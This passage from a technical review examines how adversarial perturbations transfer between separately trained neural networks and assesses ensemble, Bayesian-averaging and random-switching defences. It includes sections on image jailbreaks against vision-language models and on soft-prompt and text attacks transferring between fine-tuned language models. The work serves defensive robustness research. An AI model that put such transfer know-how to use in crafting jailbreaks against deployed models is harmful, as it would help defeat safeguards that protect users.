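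The large budgets Gupta and colleagues used may explain the lack of improvement. The smallest was an $L_\infty$ size of 0.25, which is about 64 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or eight times the usual budget for CIFAR-10. One copy may already be enough at that size. But they also report that larger budgets strengthened the attack on the source without improving transfer, which is hard to explain if transfer had already reached its maximum. With a far smaller budget, He and colleagues found that perturbations computed on nine copies transferred better than those from one.

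### Images that attack vision-language models

Vision-language models give text answers to questions about images. They usually combine a pretrained image network with a pretrained language model, joined by a smaller network called a connector. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 of these models for image jailbreaks, which are images that make a model give harmful answers to a wide range of requests.

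Every image worked on the model it was computed for, but almost none worked on any other, even when the two models shared an image network or a language model. An image computed against eight models at once succeeded on all eight but still failed on every model outside the group. These models behaved as if $\rho$ in the averaging formula were close to zero.

To find out when attacks do transfer, Schaeffer and colleagues tested models that started from the same weights, including the same random weights in the connector. In one test, the models differed only in how much additional training data they received. Another AI model scored how harmful and useful their answers were. An image computed to attack one model raised the others' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model.

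Transfer also faded as a single model continued to train. The image scored 87.5% after the model's first pass through its data but only about 40% after the third, not far above the roughly 30% scored without an attack. A shared initialisation evidently does not ensure that a perturbation will keep working as training continues.

When the sources closely resembled the target, adding more of them again improved transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues went from one such source to two and then eight, by which point transfer was almost as strong as a direct attack. However, no image transferred to one target that had the same initial weights but whose connector had been trained alone before the rest of the model. Schaeffer and colleagues compare this extra stage to giving the connector a different initialisation, and suggest that the connector is critical for transfer. The result is suggestive, but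 a separate training stage is not the same as a new random seed. A direct test would train the same model on the same data with several random initialisations of the connector.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image affects these models much as a change to a network's hidden layers would. Suppose two networks compute the same function, but the second's hidden layer of $H$ units is a random rotation of the first's. Any change to the input has the same effect on both. But the best change to the first network's hidden layer has, on average, no effect when applied to the second. The ratio of its effect on the second to its effect on the first has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{H}$, or about 0.016 with 4,096 units.

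Their experiments partly support this. Attacks on the hidden layers of the ten ResNet18 copies transferred little or not at all, with some exceptions at the first layer. In the vision-language models, attacks optimised directly on the connector's output did transfer to other models. But pixels are an input to these models, as they are to an ordinary classifier, so the comparison with hidden layers does not by itself explain why attacks on pixels fail to transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that an image can be changed in so many ways that even eight models do not constrain the attack enough.

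The attacker's goal also affects whether an attack transfers. Liu and colleagues computed perturbations on a group of image networks trained with CLIP, a method that teaches networks to match pictures with captions. These perturbations succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4o, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2024. The attack aimed to make the model see a chosen object in the picture, which is probably much easier than making it answer harmful requests in general. So the failures that Schaeffer and colleagues found do not mean that vision-language models are safe from all transferred image attacks.

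### Language models

Attacks on language models can change either the text or the vectors that represent it inside the model. Gupta and colleagues tested the second kind by placing 80 optimised vectors, called a soft prompt, before the user's request. Soft prompts optimised for one model almost always failed on independently developed models. But among 13 versions of a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model (the original and checkpoints from fine-tuning it on three datasets), a soft prompt optimised for one version often worked equally well on another. The average cosine similarity between the internal representations of two versions was above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

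Text attacks may transfer between fine-tuned versions too. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) compared a released text model with a fine-tuned one under 45 attack conditions. The rank correlation between attack success rates on the two models was 0.95, so the conditions that worked best on one also tended to work best on the other. An attacker could therefore plausibly prepare an attack on public weights and use it against a company's private fine-tuned version. However, the correlation does not show how often the same text fools both models.

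None of these results measures how attacks transfer between retrained copies of a language model. The fine-tuned models start from the same pretrained weights, while independently developed models differ in their data and training methods as well as their initial weights. A direct test would pretrain the same language model several times from different initial weights and try each copy's attacks on the others. The results for image classifiers are a weak basis for predicting the outcome, because text attacks are limited to a fixed set of words or word fragments and cannot make arbitrarily small changes.

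### Testing a model for transfer risk

A defender wants to know how vulnerable a model is before releasing it. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) argue that testing every possible attack from every possible source is infeasible. They recommend testing with more than two source models, preferably at least five, with some similar to the target and some not. They propose using regression to estimate the overall risk from the results.

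Cox and Bunzel measure similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 that compares how two networks' internal activations vary across the same inputs. As a starting point, they suggest treating two models as similar if they score above about 0.55 and dissimilar if they score below about 0.35. They report no experiments of their own, so it is unknown how well the method predicts real attacks.

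CKA could also miss differences between retrained copies. Two-layer networks that differ only in their leftover weights can have a CKA score of 1 on images in the data subspace even though their off-data gradients are unrelated. Comparing input gradients or testing the attacks would reveal this difference.

The choice of test can make the risk look too low or too high. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found that source networks from early in training produced more transferable attacks than fully trained ones. It warns that testing only with a fully trained copy of the target can therefore be highly misleading. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* warns that a common test, which allows any wrong label and an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255, can overstate how well attacks transfer. Requiring a particular wrong label makes the test stricter.

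The Magika results imply that a defender should also measure how the success rate changes as more copies are attacked together, a requirement that Cox and Bunzel do not make explicit. Testing attacks from five copies one at a time would miss the gain from attacking all five together.

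## Averaging the outputs of several copies as a defence

A defender can train several copies of a network, called the members of an ensemble, and average their outputs so that an attacker has to mislead the whole ensemble. If the members have partly different weaknesses, averaging should cancel some of those weaknesses, but it cannot cancel those that every member has.

### What averaging removes

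In the additive model used earlier to split perturbations, copy $i$ has the adversarial direction $s + r_i$, with length one, and a fraction $\rho$ of its squared length belongs to the shared part $s$. Treat this direction as the gradient of the copy's score. The gradient of the average score of $M$ copies is then $s$ plus the average of the $r_i$, and its squared length is

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M} .$$

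If averaging leaves the score unchanged, a weaker gradient means a white-box attacker needs a longer perturbation to reach the decision boundary. The table uses the earlier estimate of $\rho = 0.135$.

| Copies averaged | Squared length of gradient | Perturbation needed, relative to one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 2.1 |
| Unlimited | 0.135 | 2.7 |

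Ten copies take ten times as much computation to train and run as one, and further copies add little protection. Even the maximum gain, a factor of 2.7, is modest. The full-budget perturbations used by Ravikumar and colleagues were about eight times as long as the smallest ones that fooled a single copy, so they would still be about three times as long as needed to fool the average.

These figures are illustrative and depend heavily on $\rho$. If the copies' gradients have more in common than their finished perturbations, as the calculation for one-step attacks suggested, $\rho$ could be about 0.25 and the limit would be 2. For the fully connected MNIST networks, with an estimated cosine of 0.84, the limit would be 1.09 and averaging would be almost useless.

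The model also averages scores, while most ensembles average probabilities. When the copies are very confident, an average of probabilities works much like a vote. With two classes, the attacker then has to fool only six copies out of ten and can ignore the rest. In the linear approximation, fooling $K$ copies at once takes a perturbation

$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}}$$

times as long as fooling one. For six copies this is 1.9, slightly less than the 2.1 in the table.

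### Transferred attacks on an ensemble

In this model, averaging gives no extra protection against an attacker who doesn't know the weights. The attacker can learn only $s$ from their own copies, so a transferred perturbation lowers every member's score by about the same amount, and the average falls by that amount too. The perturbation lengths calculated for transfer attacks on one network, from 7.4 with a single source to 2.7 with unlimited sources, also apply to an ensemble of any size.

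Kariyappa and Qureshi's results fit this prediction. They attacked an ordinary ensemble of five ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using adversarial images crafted on five separately trained networks of the same design. An iterated attack with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.03 (just under 8 brightness levels) reduced the target ensemble's accuracy from 88.9% to 8.6%.

### Averaging over a Bayesian posterior

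Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, reached a much more hopeful conclusion about a related kind of average. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single fixed set. The distribution starts as a prior, chosen before training, and Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior by giving more probability to weights that fit the data well. To classify an image, one draws many networks from the posterior and averages their outputs.

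They prove that, at almost every point in the data, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input averages to zero over the posterior. The proof assumes very large networks, unlimited training data that lie on a smooth surface in input space, and a prior that does not favour any of the networks that fit the data. Every network in the posterior then has zero loss everywhere on the surface, so the loss cannot rise along the surface and any gradient must point off it. For each network, there is another with the same outputs on the data and the opposite gradient. Both fit the data equally well, so they have the same posterior probability and their gradients cancel.

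This is the same effect as the cancellation of the $r_i$. The shared part also vanishes, but only because the theorem assumes that every network classifies all possible data perfectly. Real networks make errors, and they can share weaknesses along the directions in which photographs vary.

Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the complete cancellation as a conjecture in the earlier paper and prove it for infinitely wide networks whose data lie in a linear subspace. In that limit, the average output is a weighted sum of kernel values $K(x, x_i)$, one for each training image $x_i$. Take a kernel that depends only on the product $x \cdot x_i$, so that $K(x, x_i) = g(x \cdot x_i)$, and let $v$ be a direction perpendicular to all the data. Then

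$$v \cdot \nabla_x K(x, x_i) = g'(x \cdot x_i)\; v \cdot x_i = 0 ,$$

because $v \cdot x_i = 0$. The kernels of fully connected networks also depend on the length of $x$, but since $v \cdot x = 0$ for any image in the subspace, the result is the same. It holds for any number of training images. Each network drawn from the posterior can still have a large off-data gradient, and only the average is zero.

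Bortolussi and colleagues warn that averaging works only if opposite gradients are equally likely, which is not true of every distribution of weights. Random initialisation seems to meet this condition in the simple cases discussed earlier. A bell curve centred on zero produces the leftover weights $r$ and $-r$ with equal probability, so an ensemble of linear classifiers or of Melamed and colleagues' two-layer networks should lose its off-data gradient as more copies are added.

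The weaknesses within the data subspace would remain after averaging. Tsilivis and Kempe computed perturbations from the average of infinitely many very wide copies, and these perturbations fooled trained networks. The averaged function evidently still has adversarial directions that individual copies share.

### Attacks that failed for the wrong reason

Carbone and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They drew weights from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which takes a lot of computation but becomes exact in the long run, and with variational inference, an approximation that takes less. The average gradient shrank as they drew more networks and was close to zero with 100. They then attacked 500 images, changing each pixel by at most 0.1 and using 250 networks to compute each gradient, and compared the results with randomly raising or lowering every pixel by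 0.1. The table gives accuracy on the altered images.

| Dataset and method | Random signs | One-step attack | Iterated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational inference | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four cases, random changes did more damage than attacks that used the weights. Carbone and colleagues took this as a sign that vanishing gradients protect the network. But the random changes used the same budget, so harmful perturbations do exist within it. In the last row, a competent attack would have left an accuracy of at most 74.4%, so the 91.6% reflects a failure of the attack.

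Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, found the causes in the published code. The code applied softmax twice, which distorts the gradient. Some scores were so large that the computed gradients rounded to zero. It also averaged the gradients of the members' separate losses, when it should have used the gradient of the loss of their average prediction.

The last mistake matters for any ensemble. With two classes, let $p_i$ be the probability that member $i$ gives to the correct label and $z_i$ its score for that label. The two gradients are

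$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (1-p_i)\,\nabla_x z_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\frac{1}{M\bar p}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\nabla_x z_i ,$$

where $\bar p$ is the average probability. Suppose one member is already fooled, with $p = 0.01$, and another is still correct, with $p = 0.9$. The first formula gives the fooled member about ten times the weight of the other, so the attack keeps pushing on a network that it has already beaten. The second gives the correct member about nine times the weight of the fooled one.

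After correcting the errors, Feng and colleagues measured accuracies of 2.2% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.07% for variational inference on MNIST under a 40-step attack. Their standard MNIST budget is 0.3, three times that of Carbone and colleagues, which may explain some of the drop. They dispute the claim that these experiments support the theorem, but not the theorem itself.

They also trained their own networks and found no meaningful advantage for the Bayesian ones. With a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, a convolutional network sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo kept 0.6% accuracy and an ordinary one kept 1.1%. With a budget of 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, they kept 6.7% and 8.0%. Large budgets can hide a moderate difference because almost every network fails, but Feng and colleagues saw no significant difference at smaller budgets either. This counts against even the modest benefit that the averaging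 formula predicts, at least for networks drawn from a posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo takes so much computation that they could test it only on a network with about 100,000 weights.

### Ensembles that differ only in their initial weights

Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2017) tested plain ensembles in *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*. They trained ten small convolutional networks from different random weights and averaged their output probabilities. They attacked each ensemble using either one member's loss gradient or the average of all ten members' loss gradients. The table gives accuracy under attack.

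| Dataset and attack | One network, attacked directly | Ensemble, gradient of one member | Ensemble, average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one step, budget 0.3 | 37.9% | 61.0% | 45.2% |
| MNIST, iterated, budget 0.2 | 9.1% | 65.2% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10, one step, budget 0.03 | 17.8% | 45.4% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, iterated, budget 0.02 | 11.9% | 52.3% | 68.3% |

Averaging also raised accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images from 79.8% to 84.5%, which few defences do.

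The iterated results are odd, because an attack on all ten members did less damage than an attack on one. Strauss and colleagues suggest that the members' gradients point towards different maxima and block each other. Their attack handled such conflicts badly because it took eight steps, each an eighth of the budget, so a pixel reached the full budget only if every step moved it in the same direction. Conflicting gradients reverse some steps, which leaves the perturbation smaller than the budget allows. The attack also averaged the members' separate losses, a mistake that Feng and colleagues later described. The figures of 88.8% and 68.3% are therefore poor measures of the ensembles' robustness, and even the lower figures are only upper limits on it.

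*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports results for ordinary ensembles of ResNet-20 networks that started from different weights. On CIFAR-10, ten steps of projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.01, about 2.6 brightness levels, reduced accuracy to 23.4% for three-member ensembles and 37.4% for five-member ensembles. More members helped, as the averaging formula predicts. When the budget doubled to 0.02, the three-member ensemble's accuracy was only 6.6%, so a plain ensemble this small offers almost no protection against the usual budget of 8 brightness levels.

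### Training members to have different gradients

If shared directions limit what averaging can do, one remedy is to train the members together and penalise them for sharing. Kariyappa and Qureshi add a penalty based on the cosines between the members' input gradients $g_a$ and $g_b$:

$$\log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(g_a, g_b)\big) .$$

The penalty is a smooth substitute for the largest cosine between any two members' gradients, and it has a weight of 0.5 relative to the average classification loss. The networks use leaky ReLU units, which respond slightly to negative inputs, because ordinary ReLU gradients contain too many zeros for the penalty to train the network well.

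The penalty reduced the largest cosine between members, and transferred attacks became much less effective. The table shows results for five-member ResNet-20 ensembles on CIFAR-10, attacked with adversarial examples made on another five-member ensemble with a budget of 0.03. The momentum attack averages gradients over successive steps.

| Training of the target | Clean accuracy | Iterated attack | Momentum attack |
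|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 8.6% | 10.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 84.0% | 67.7% | 50.0% |
| Adversarial training on another network's perturbations | 87.9% | 79.6% | 66.5% |
| Both | 84.7% | 79.7% | 74.1% |

Training on perturbations from another network protected the ensemble better than the gradient penalty did, and it reduced clean accuracy less. With a budget of 0.09, the momentum attack lowered the accuracy of the ensemble that used only the gradient penalty to 11.7%.

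Some of the gain may also have come from training on noisy images. Kariyappa and Qureshi added these to the training data of the penalised ensembles, but do not describe doing the same for the ordinary ones. Strauss and colleagues found that training on noisy images raised a single CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under the iterated attack from 11.9% to 30.8%.

More importantly, Kariyappa and Qureshi tested no white-box attacks and left attacks computed on penalised ensembles to future work. An attacker who knows the training method could train several ensembles with the same penalty and compute attacks on them. A similar defence for Magika failed against an attacker who did this.

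Geometry also limits how far gradients can point away from each other. The average cosine between $M$ gradients of equal length cannot be lower than $-1/(M-1)$, which is $-0.25$ for five members, because the squared length of their sum cannot be negative. At that limit the gradients add up to zero, so an attack on the average score has no direction to follow. But an attacker can still aim at a majority. By the formula for fooling $K$ copies, with $-0.25$ in place of $\rho$, fooling three of the five takes a perturbation about 2.4 times as long as fooling one, compared with 1.7 times when the gradients are perpendicular.

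In *Defending Adversarial Examples by Negative Correlation Ensemble*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object that the penalty controls the directions of the gradients but not their lengths. Suppose ten members have perpendicular gradients. If all have length 1, the squared length of the average is 0.10. If one instead has length 5, the squared length of the average rises to 0.34, and the attacker can concentrate on that member. Luo and colleagues add a second penalty that keeps the lengths balanced. They report better robustness than earlier diversity methods, but the geometric limit on the cosines applies to their method too.

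### Training members to make different mistakes

Pang and colleagues train the members to disagree about which wrong labels are most likely, without constraining their gradients. For each training image, they treat each member's probabilities for the nine wrong labels as a vector and scale it to length one. They define the ensemble's diversity as the squared volume spanned by these vectors. For two members, this is $1-\cos^2\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between their vectors. Because the vectors leave out the correct label, all members can still agree on it. The training objective rewards the logarithm of this diversity and the entropy of the average prediction, which measures how evenly that prediction spreads its probability over the labels.

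Pang and colleagues found that perturbations with a budget of 0.05 transferred much less between members after this training. Three-member CIFAR-10 ensembles had the following accuracies under white-box attacks.

| Attack | Ordinary ensemble | Entropy reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, budget 0.01 | 23.4% | 43.2% | 48.4% |
| Projected gradient descent, budget 0.02 | 6.6% | 26.8% | 30.4% |

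At the larger budget, the entropy reward alone accounts for 85% of the improvement, though it does not explicitly ask the members to disagree. Pang and colleagues note that their ensembles became more diverse under this reward anyway. But its direct effect is to lower confidence. They derive the probability $q$ that the optimal network gives to the correct label:

$$\frac{1}{q} = \frac{\alpha}{M}\,\log\frac{9q}{1-q} ,$$

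where $\alpha$ is the weight of the entropy reward. With $\alpha = 2$ and three members, $q$ is only about 0.59. With five members it rises to about 0.75, so the reward affects confidence less. The benefit shrinks as well: with a budget of 0.01, the two rewards together add 25 percentage points for three members and only 7 for five. This pattern suggests that the lower confidence matters more than the disagreement.

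Training towards a fixed, moderate confidence can flatten the loss around an image without moving the decision boundary much. Results on MNIST suggest this. With a budget of 0.15, an iterated attack reduced accuracy to 73.6% when it started at the original image, but to 41.0% when it started at a random point nearby. The starting point should not matter this much unless the gradient at the original image is misleading. Both attacks took only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget.

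Feng and colleagues point out that many published defences have failed when researchers implemented known attacks carefully or adapted them to the defence. They cite *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), which broke the method of Pang and colleagues, among other defences.

### Fragile members

Making members fail on different perturbations does not make any of them harder to fool. If $M$ members have perpendicular gradients and boundaries at the same distance $r$, an attacker can fool all of them with a perturbation of length $r\sqrt{M}$ by adding together the perturbations that fool each one. An ensemble would need 100 such members to match one network whose boundary is ten times as far away. An attacker who has the weights does not rely on transfer, so low transfer between members is a poor measure of an ensemble's robustness.

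A defender could instead use disagreement between the members to detect attacks, by rejecting images on which their average prediction is uncertain. This should catch perturbations that fool only a few members. Feng and colleagues tested it with Bayesian networks on sets of images that were half clean and half adversarial. They rejected the most uncertain images first and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50% and the worst possible detector 12.5%.

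The attack spent 40 steps on changing the label and another 40 on raising the networks' confidence in the new one. On CIFAR-10, three approximate Bayesian methods scored about 20%, so the detector mostly rejected clean images and kept adversarial ones. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did better, with 60% on MNIST but 41% on Fashion-MNIST. An attacker can use the shared component to evade the detector, because a perturbation that goes far enough along a direction common to all members makes them predict the same wrong label.

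### Ensembles and adversarial training

Adversarial training reduces the weaknesses that averaging leaves behind, because it makes each network harder to fool. Feng and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, at the perturbation sizes researchers normally use, only results obtained with adversarial training had held up over time. The ensembles that Pang and colleagues trained for diversity kept 30.4% accuracy against a ten-step attack with perturbations of up to about 5 brightness levels. The single adversarially trained network that Haldar and colleagues used for comparison kept 47% against larger perturbations, of up to 8 levels.

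Combining the two methods helps less than their separate results might suggest. Pang and colleagues trained ensembles on images perturbed by projected gradient descent. Under the same kind of attack with a budget of 0.02, these ensembles were 32.8% accurate, and adding the two rewards raised this to 36.2%. Since the attack was again only ten steps long, the 3.4-point gain may not hold under a stronger one.

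*Comment on Adv-BNN* (2019) raised a similar objection to the claim that an adversarially trained Bayesian network is more robust than an ordinary adversarially trained network. The Bayesian network draws new weights for each prediction, so its gradients are random too. An attack adjusted for this randomness lowered its accuracy, and better-chosen training settings made the ordinary network more robust than the reported baseline. With both changes, there was no strong evidence that the Bayesian network was more robust.

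Averaging may also cancel less when the members are adversarially trained, because this training may raise the shared fraction $\rho$ and so lower the limit of $1/\sqrt{\rho}$. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* suggests that it raises $\rho$, while results from Mądry and colleagues' MNIST copies suggest the opposite.

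## Switching between copies at random as a defence

An averaged ensemble has to run every copy on every input. Picking one copy at random for each input and returning its answer takes less computation. Even an attacker who has the weights of every copy cannot know which one will be picked.

If the defender picks copy $i$ with probability $\alpha_i$, the chance of a correct answer on a perturbed image is

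$$A(x+\delta) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathbf{1}\big[f_i(x+\delta) = y\big] ,$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if copy $i$ gives the correct label and 0 if it does not. A perturbation that fools three of ten equally likely copies therefore succeeds 30% of the time.

Transfer rates give a first estimate of how much random switching helps. If an attacker fools one of $M$ copies and the perturbation transfers to each of the others at rate $t$, the attack succeeds with probability $(1 + (M-1)t)/M$. For ten copies, the transfer rates that Ravikumar and colleagues measured give a success probability of about 14% for perturbations that stop at the decision boundary and 91% for projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255.

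Switching is also less accurate on ordinary images than averaging the copies' predictions, because its accuracy is only the average of the copies' individual accuracies. The same photograph can get different labels on different occasions. Summers and Dinneen's retrained copies disagreed on about one CIFAR-10 test image in ten.

### An attacker who knows one copy

Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, trained pools of 10, 20 and 50 small convolutional networks from different initial weights. The attacker had full access to one network drawn at random from the pool, and a second random draw decided which network answered. They ran Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ attack, aiming for a chosen wrong label, on 1,000 test images and repeated each experiment ten times.

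The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a pool of 50 networks. With a larger confidence margin, the perturbation pushes the input further past the attacked network's decision boundary. The last column gives accuracy for a defence that needs fewer resources, which adds a little random noise to the attacked network's weights instead of switching to another network.

| Confidence margin | Average $L_2$ length | Random copy | Vote of all 50 copies | Attacked copy with noisy weights |
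|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.332 | 80.7% | 89.1% | 69.7% |
| 5 | 0.510 | 76.3% | 86.9% | 8.9% |
| 10 | 0.705 | 72.7% | 81.7% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 1.153 | 57.5% | 63.0% | 7.1% |

A single network classified about 84% of images correctly without an attack, but almost none of the images perturbed specifically to fool it. Adding noise to its weights protected it only from perturbations that stopped at the decision boundary, while a separately trained copy still classified most images with longer perturbations correctly. Networks close to one solution evidently share far more of their adversarial weaknesses than retrained copies do. The defence was less effective on the German Traffic Sign dataset, where a random copy from the pool of 50 classified only 33.4% of images correctly with the largest margin.

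Pool size made little difference, apparently because each repetition used one pair of networks for all 1,000 images, one to attack and one to classify. Unless the same network filled both roles, the experiment measured transfer from one copy to another, which doesn't depend on how many more are in the pool. This would also explain the spread in the results. With 20 networks and a margin of 5, accuracy averaged 70.8% with a standard deviation of 23.6 points, which is what nine repetitions at 78.7% and one at zero would give. The zero would come from a repetition in which the attacked network also classified the images. Zhou and colleagues attribute large spreads elsewhere in their results to similar coincidences.

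The vote did better than the random copy because the attack fooled only a minority of the members. When an attack fools most of them, a vote does worse than a random copy. If nine copies err independently, their majority vote is right 73% of the time when each copy is right 60% of the time, but only 27% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. Zhou and colleagues saw this reversal when they attacked ten networks at once and then classified the attacked inputs with networks drawn again from the same pool of 100. At margins of 5 and above, a single network was more accurate than a vote of ten.

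Their results for $L_\infty$ attacks are less reliable. With a budget of 0.03, a copy chosen at random from a pool of ten kept 71.7% accuracy, but an undefended network attacked directly also kept 43.5%. Mądry and colleagues had reduced an undefended network to 1.2% with a seven-step attack and almost the same budget. An attack is less likely to succeed when it must produce a particular wrong label, but the untargeted version, with 100 steps, still left the undefended network at 37.8%.

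Zhou and colleagues also consider an attacker who trains their own ensemble, and argue that the defender can always train more networks that the attacker has not seen. In the Magika experiments, however, a new seed gave little protection from attacks computed on many copies. New copies share a direction with the old ones, so training more of them does not help against an attacker who has learned that direction.

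### Hierarchical random switching

Wang and colleagues used a scatter plot of the copies' adversarial images to motivate switching. They wanted many variants without training each one separately. Their method, hierarchical random switching, splits a network into consecutive blocks, each with several parallel channels that have the same structure but different weights. For each input, the defence picks one channel per block at random, and the chosen channels form a complete network, called a path.

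Wang and colleagues train the blocks from the bottom up. For the first block, they train several complete networks from different initial weights, keep the first part of each as a channel, and freeze it. They then train the second block's channels from random initial weights while the first block keeps switching between its frozen channels. Each new channel therefore learns to work with every channel below it. With 30 channels in each of two blocks, 60 rounds of training produce 900 paths.

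In the CIFAR-10 version, the 900 paths contain only 30 different sets of convolutional layers, so they are not equivalent to 900 retrained copies. The first block contains all four convolutional layers and the first fully connected layer. Two paths that share a first block extract the same features from the pixels, and their adversarial directions are probably more alike than those of separate copies.

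Switching reduced accuracy only slightly, from 79.17% to 78.69%. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, projected gradient descent made the defended network give the attacker's chosen label 51.1% of the time. A version with Carlini and Wagner's loss function succeeded 54.5% of the time. Both attacks succeeded every time against the three other random defences that Wang and colleagues tested, which drop units or add noise inside a single network.

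A smaller experiment separates the effects of the blocks and the number of channels. It used five channels per block and the attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss. Since all versions have the same number of weights, the one-block version is presumably five complete networks, so it directly tests switching between retrained copies. The table gives the attack's success rate.

| Budget, in brightness levels out of 255 | One block, 5 paths | Two blocks, 25 paths | Three blocks, 125 paths |
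|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 16.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 35.6% | 33.7% |
| 6 | 76.7% | 64.3% | 55.2% |
| 8 | 85.5% | 81.2% | 65.9% |

Switching between five copies protected well against very small perturbations but not much against those of the usual size. The third block helped at the usual size but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images to 74.9%.

### How strong the attacks were

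The success rates of 51.1% and 54.5% probably understate the danger. All the attacks were targeted, so an attack counted as a failure if a path gave a wrong label other than the target. At the same budget, Nakkiran's targeted perturbations transferred to a new ResNet18 copy 52.1% of the time, while Ravikumar and colleagues, who counted any wrong label, found a rate of 89.9%. An untargeted attack on the switching network might show a similar increase.

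Wang and colleagues computed the gradient in three ways. The standard attack used a path drawn at random at each step. A second attack averaged the gradients from ten random draws at each step and did only slightly better. The third attacked one fixed path throughout and did worse than the standard attack, as one would expect if the paths have partly different weaknesses.

The stated step size raises a further problem. Wang and colleagues give it as 0.1 and describe pixel values as running from 0 to 1, where the budget of 8/255 is about 0.031. At each step, a pixel's perturbation changes from $\delta$ to

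$$\mathrm{clip}(\delta \pm 0.1,\; -0.031,\; 0.031) .$$

Since $\delta$ already lies between −0.031 and 0.031, the result is one of these two limits, whatever $\delta$ was. The signs of the final perturbation therefore depend only on the last gradient, which comes from one path or from an average of ten draws. With small steps, the perturbation would have combined gradients from all 100 steps.

In the additive model with $\rho = 0.135$ and a large pool, the gradient of one random copy has a cosine of 0.37 with the shared direction, and the average of ten such gradients has a cosine of 0.78. An attack that combines more gradients should do better, although Wang and colleagues saw no significant gain from averaging more than ten per step. The attack code may also have used a different pixel scale. If pixel values ran from 0 to 255, a step of 0.1 would be small enough.

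Results on the other defences do not show whether the attack was strong enough. Their gradients vary much less from draw to draw, so even an attack that does not retain information from its earlier steps can beat them. Wang and colleagues found that defences with more variable gradients resisted attacks better, and took this as support for switching. But variable gradients also make it harder for an attack to find harmful perturbations that exist, so the correlation cannot show that such perturbations are rare.

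### Only one copy has to fail

An attacker has to find a weakness common to all of a switching network's variants only if the attack must succeed every time. Wang and colleagues argue that an attack always has to find such a weakness, but for a single success, the perturbation only needs to fool the variant that happens to answer, and the attacker can send the same image again to get a new draw. By the earlier formula for independent attempts, five tries at a success rate of 51.1% would succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.489^5 \approx 0.97$.

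If an attacker reuses a fixed set of perturbed images, five tries succeed on at most 97% of them. The actual rate depends on how the 51.1% average arises. If every image fools about half the paths, five tries succeed 97% of the time. If half the images fool every path and the rest fool none, the rate stays at 51% however many tries the attacker makes. If the share of fooled paths is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across images, five tries succeed on 83% of them. Katzir and Elovici's CIFAR-10 perturbations mostly fooled either a large majority of copies or hardly any, so the true figure could be well below 97%. However, an attacker can also compute a new perturbation for each try.

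Repeated tries also complicate the comparison with adversarial training. Wang and colleagues rank defences by the reduction in attack success per point of accuracy lost. Under projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10, hierarchical random switching scores 35.4 and adversarial training 7.4. But an adversarially trained network always gives the same answer for the same image, so a perturbation that fails once will always fail. Two defences that stop the same share of first attempts can therefore offer very different protection against an attacker who retries.

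A defender could compute the random choice from the image itself, so that an identical image always reaches the same copy. The attacker could get round this by changing one pixel by one brightness level, which would trigger a new random choice without noticeably weakening the perturbation.

### Switching compared with averaging

The additive model also shows how switching compares with averaging when the attacker has all the weights. Suppose five linear copies have equal scores on an image, gradients of equal length, and a cosine of 0.135 between any two gradients. The earlier formula for fooling $K$ copies at once then gives the shortest perturbation that fools any given number of them.

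| Length, relative to fooling one copy | Copies fooled | Success against switching | Fools a majority vote | Fools the average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 | 20% | No | No |
| 1.33 | 2 | 40% | No | No |
| 1.54 | 3 | 60% | Yes | No |
| 1.69 | 4 | 80% | Yes | No |
| 1.80 | 5 | 100% | Yes | Yes |

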